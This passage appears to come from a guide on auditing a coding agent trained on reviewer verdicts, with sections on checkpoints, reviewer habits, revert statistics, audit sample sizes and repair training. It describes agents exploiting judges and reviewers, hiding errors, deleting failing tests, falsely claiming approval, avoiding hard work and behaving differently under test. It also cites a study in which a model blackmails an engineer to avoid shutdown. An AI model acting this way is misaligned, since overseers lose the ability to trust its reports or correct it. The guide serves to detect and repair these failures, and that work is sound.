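Up to the early checkpoint, all three measurements rise by similar amounts, so the agent is probably getting better. Between the early and middle checkpoints, the maintainer accepts many more changes but the expert passes hardly any more. The judge still predicts the maintainer's verdicts well, so the problem is in those verdicts. After the middle checkpoint, the judge's acceptance rate keeps rising while the maintainer's stays flat, which means the agent has found something that affects only the judge's verdicts. The expert's results also fall, so the auditor should reject the final checkpoint. The early checkpoint is the safest choice because later training added defects that the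 maintainer doesn't catch.

The auditor can confirm the problem with the maintainer's verdicts by counting false acceptances, which are changes the maintainer accepted but the expert failed. Suppose the expert failed 48 early changes and 47 middle ones, and the maintainer accepted 15 of those early changes and 32 of those middle ones. The false acceptance rate would have risen from 31% to 68%. Wen and colleagues found the same kind of rise in their experiments.

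A flat result on 100 bugs doesn't rule out a real change. If 13 bugs went from fail to pass between the early and middle checkpoints and 12 went the other way, the true change could be anywhere from about −9 to +11 percentage points. Reviewing all four checkpoints would also take the expert 400 hours. An auditor with less time could have the expert review only the first and last checkpoints, and add the middle ones if the measurements disagree.

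The expert can be wrong too, so a second expert should repeat part of the slow review. It also helps to have the maintainer take a second look at some of the changes that the expert failed, with a full hour, the log and the test results. If the maintainer rejects them, the ordinary reviews were too short or left out something important. If the maintainer still accepts them, the maintainer and the expert disagree about the standard, and somebody has to settle that before more training.

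### Separating the standard from the reviewer's habits

A random sample of bugs may include few cases where the maintainer's habits conflict with the standard, so the auditor should also assemble a set of them. Suppose the maintainer tends to refuse changes that touch many files. The auditor could collect 40 bugs that need such a change but that a small patch can appear to fix, and 40 equally difficult bugs that a small patch does fix. The expert then counts the agent's sound fixes before and after training. If sound fixes rise from 60% to 80% on the bugs that need only a small patch but fall from 60% to 20% on those that need a large change, the agent has learned to avoid large changes even when the standard requires them. If both rates rise, this habit is probably not a problem, though the agent may have learned others that the auditor didn't think of.

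If the agent can see who will review its work, the auditor can give it the same bug several times and change only the reviewer's name. The quality of the fix should stay the same. If the agent tests its code less when the named reviewer never opens the test files, it has learned that reviewer's habits.

A new reviewer who had no part in the training verdicts can apply the same written standard to show whether the gain depends on one person's taste. Reviewers differ in how strict they are, so the auditor should compare the gains rather than the acceptance rates. If the original maintainer's acceptance rate rose from 44% to 80% and the new reviewer's rose from 30% to 64%, the gain carried over almost completely. If the new reviewer's rate rose only to 38%, most of the gain came from pleasing the original maintainer. A gain that carries over still doesn't prove that the code is better, because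 both reviewers may overlook the same defects.

Evidence that the first reviewer never saw can reveal those shared oversights. For the date bug, the auditor could run the program on a thousand malformed dates and count how many it reports. The auditor could also use hidden tests, timing measurements and the full log of the agent's commands. This evidence is no longer an independent check if the developer uses it to train the agent or choose the checkpoint. A practical solution is to divide it in two before the audit, so that the developer can use one half to find and fix problems while the auditor keeps the other for the final decision.

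### Waiting to see what happens to the code

Some defects appear only after people have used the code for a while. The auditor can follow merged changes for several months and count how many were reverted (undone), how many needed a later fix, and how many led to user complaints. The agent can't easily influence these counts by writing a persuasive description, but they leave out defects that nobody notices.

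*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging a change written with AI, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same project.

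Over the same period, the share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. If the extra code had been obviously broken, less careful review should have led to more reverts and fixes. He and colleagues therefore treat the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

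The results can't show that quality stayed the same. Reverts miss defects nobody has noticed and code that works but is hard to maintain. Someone who finds a defect may also repair it instead of undoing the change, and the study's measure of later fixes counted only those by the original author. Pull requests marked as AI-written were about 6 percentage points less likely to be reverts, but this measures how often they undid other changes, not how often somebody later undid them. The company's number of pull requests roughly tripled, so even a steady share of reverts would mean roughly three times as many reverts.

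Growth in pull requests can also make the share of reverts look too low. Tripling in 13 months means growing by about 9% a month. If people take three months to discover and undo a bad change, this month's reverts come from a month with 23% fewer pull requests. A true revert rate of 2% would then look like about 1.5%. An auditor can avoid this by grouping changes by the month they were merged and counting how many in each group were reverted within 90 days.

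Reverts are too rare for an auditor to use them to detect small changes in quality. If people normally revert 2% of pull requests within 90 days, the auditor would need about 1,100 pull requests from the agent, and as many for comparison, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4%. At ten a day, the agent would take almost four months to produce that many, and the auditor would then have to wait 90 days to see whether the last ones were reverted. Delayed outcomes are therefore more useful for monitoring an agent after its release than for deciding whether to release it.

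A low revert rate may also become less informative as people read less of the code. The 2026 study *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People typically reviewed a smaller share of the pull requests that used AI than of the others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines on the pull requests that used AI had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level.

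### How many clean audits are enough

An auditor may want to know how often the agent makes a serious mistake, such as hiding an error or deleting a failing test. Suppose the expert examines *n* randomly chosen changes and finds no such mistake. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of this result is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

For *f* = 5% and *n* = 59, the chance of finding no failures is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. After 59 clean audits, the auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. The table gives the numbers for other failure rates and for an audit that finds one failure.

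| Failure rate to rule out | Audits needed with no failures | Audits needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

If each audit takes an hour, ruling out a 5% failure rate takes about a week and a half of full-time work, and ruling out 1% takes seven or eight weeks. Ruling out 0.1%, the rate at which the untrained agent in the earlier example claimed that the maintainer had already approved its change, would take about a year and a half. For failures this rare, an automatic search of all the agent's logs would be more practical, if the developer knows what to look for.

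A small audit will also fail many good agents. An agent that fails 1% of the time has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 cases without a failure. Making a small change and trying again after each failed audit weakens the guarantee. If none of the changes helps, an agent that fails 5% of the time has a 39% chance of passing at least one of ten separate 59-case audits. The auditor should therefore choose the sample size in advance and require a larger sample after a failed attempt.

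The calculation also assumes that the sample represents the agent's future work. Suppose 5% of tasks involve database changes, and the agent makes a serious mistake on 60% of those but never on anything else. Its overall failure rate is 3%, so it has about a 17% chance of passing 59 random audits. Only about three of those audits would cover database changes. Any kind of work where mistakes are especially harmful needs its own sample.

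Finally, the calculation assumes that the expert finds every failure. If the expert finds only 80% of them, the auditor needs 74 clean audits instead of 59. The developer of the coding agent could estimate this percentage by planting a defect in the agent. In a blind exercise at Anthropic, one team trained a model with a hidden tendency to do whatever reward models favour, then gave it to four other teams to investigate, along with a sample of its training data. The developer could train a copy of the agent to catch every error, and see whether the expert discovers the habit without knowing what to look for. Reading a model's internal activity may help with this. Research published in Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team reports its work, used a tool that describes this activity in words. Automated auditors with the tool were better at finding the cause of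 a planted defect than auditors using other methods, even without the training data.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model because it mentioned being tested so often. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that such remarks have little effect on what reasoning models do. The auditor can reduce this risk by drawing part of the sample from pull requests the agent has already submitted in ordinary use.

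### Repairing what the audit finds

If the audit finds that the agent hides errors, the obvious fix is to train it on similar cases until it stops. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested this kind of fix at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They used fictional situations in which a model had a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved unethically in 22% of these situations.

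The researchers generated thousands of situations similar to the test and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 responses in which it had resisted the temptation to misbehave. The misbehaviour rate fell only to 15%. They then generated responses with extra instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its values, and removed those instructions before training. The best version reduced the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

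In another set of training data, the user faced the difficult ethical problem instead. The user asked for advice, and the model explained what to do and why. After training on only 3 million tokens of this data, the model did as well on the original test as it had with 85 million tokens of cases resembling the test. It also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

The change of situation doesn't explain this result by itself. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate on the original test was 19%, hardly better than before training. The quality of the explanations seems to have mattered a lot, just as Ye and Benton's judges lasted longer when they learned from full critiques.

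For the coding agent, training on the test would mean penalising 500 fixes that hide failures by catching every error. The agent might then pass the same audit but hide failures in another way, for example by replacing malformed dates with today's date. The training would also make the audit useless for detecting the problem. It might be better to train on varied examples that explain why a program should report input it can't read, then test the agent on a kind of failure that appears in none of them.

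This is still an analogy, since Kutasov and colleagues studied ethical behaviour, mostly in smaller and older Claude models. They also don't claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking in training that rewards it. If the maintainer keeps accepting changes that hide errors, good explanations may not outweigh thousands of rewards for doing the opposite.

Anthropic's later assessment was more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the May results, which showed that some methods carry over better than others, but it means that a developer can't assume a repair has worked outside the tested cases.

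Training against tests doesn't always produce such a narrow repair. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods that improved a model's results on several safety benchmarks at once. The study covered ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Using several benchmarks may have made it harder to find a repair that worked on only one. A maintainer's project has no set of public benchmarks for its own standard, so the auditor would have to build several different tests of each failure.

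The result of a repair can also depend on what the model learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values. A developer who moves to a new base model should therefore repeat the audit, even if the verdicts and the training method stay the same.

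### Symptoms, causes and remedies

The table lists the most likely cause of each result, but a result can have several causes. The auditor should confirm a cause with one of the tests above before the developer spends weeks on a remedy.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's scores rise but the maintainer's verdicts stay flat | The agent is exploiting the judge, or its work has become unlike the judge's training examples | Collect fresh verdicts with reasons, update the judge, and restart from an earlier checkpoint |
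| The maintainer's verdicts improve but the expert's results stay flat | The agent produces defects that the maintainer overlooks | Show the maintainer the missing evidence, allow more time, and correct the affected verdicts before training again |
| The expert's results improve but the maintainer's verdicts stay flat | The maintainer refuses good work for reasons outside the standard | Compare the maintainer's reasons with the expert's, and leave unrelated refusals out of training |
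| All three measurements stay flat | There are too few verdicts, or attempts at the same task nearly all get the same reward | Use tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeds, and collect verdicts on separate parts of the work |
| The acceptance rate rises but the agent completes fewer tasks | The agent avoids work that it might fail | Count unnecessary questions and missing changes as failures |
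| A new reviewer sees much less improvement than the first | The agent has learned one person's preferences | Agree on written rules and train on verdicts from several reviewers |
| All three measurements improve but more code needs reverting or fixing later | The defects are hard to see during any review | Trace the failures to their causes and add checks for them to the slow review |
| The agent passes a repeated audit but fails a new kind of case | The repair was too narrow | Train on varied examples with explanations, and keep new kinds of cases for the next audit |
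| The agent does better in tests than in ordinary use | It recognises the tests, or the tests are easier than real work | Audit a random sample of work that the agent has already submitted |
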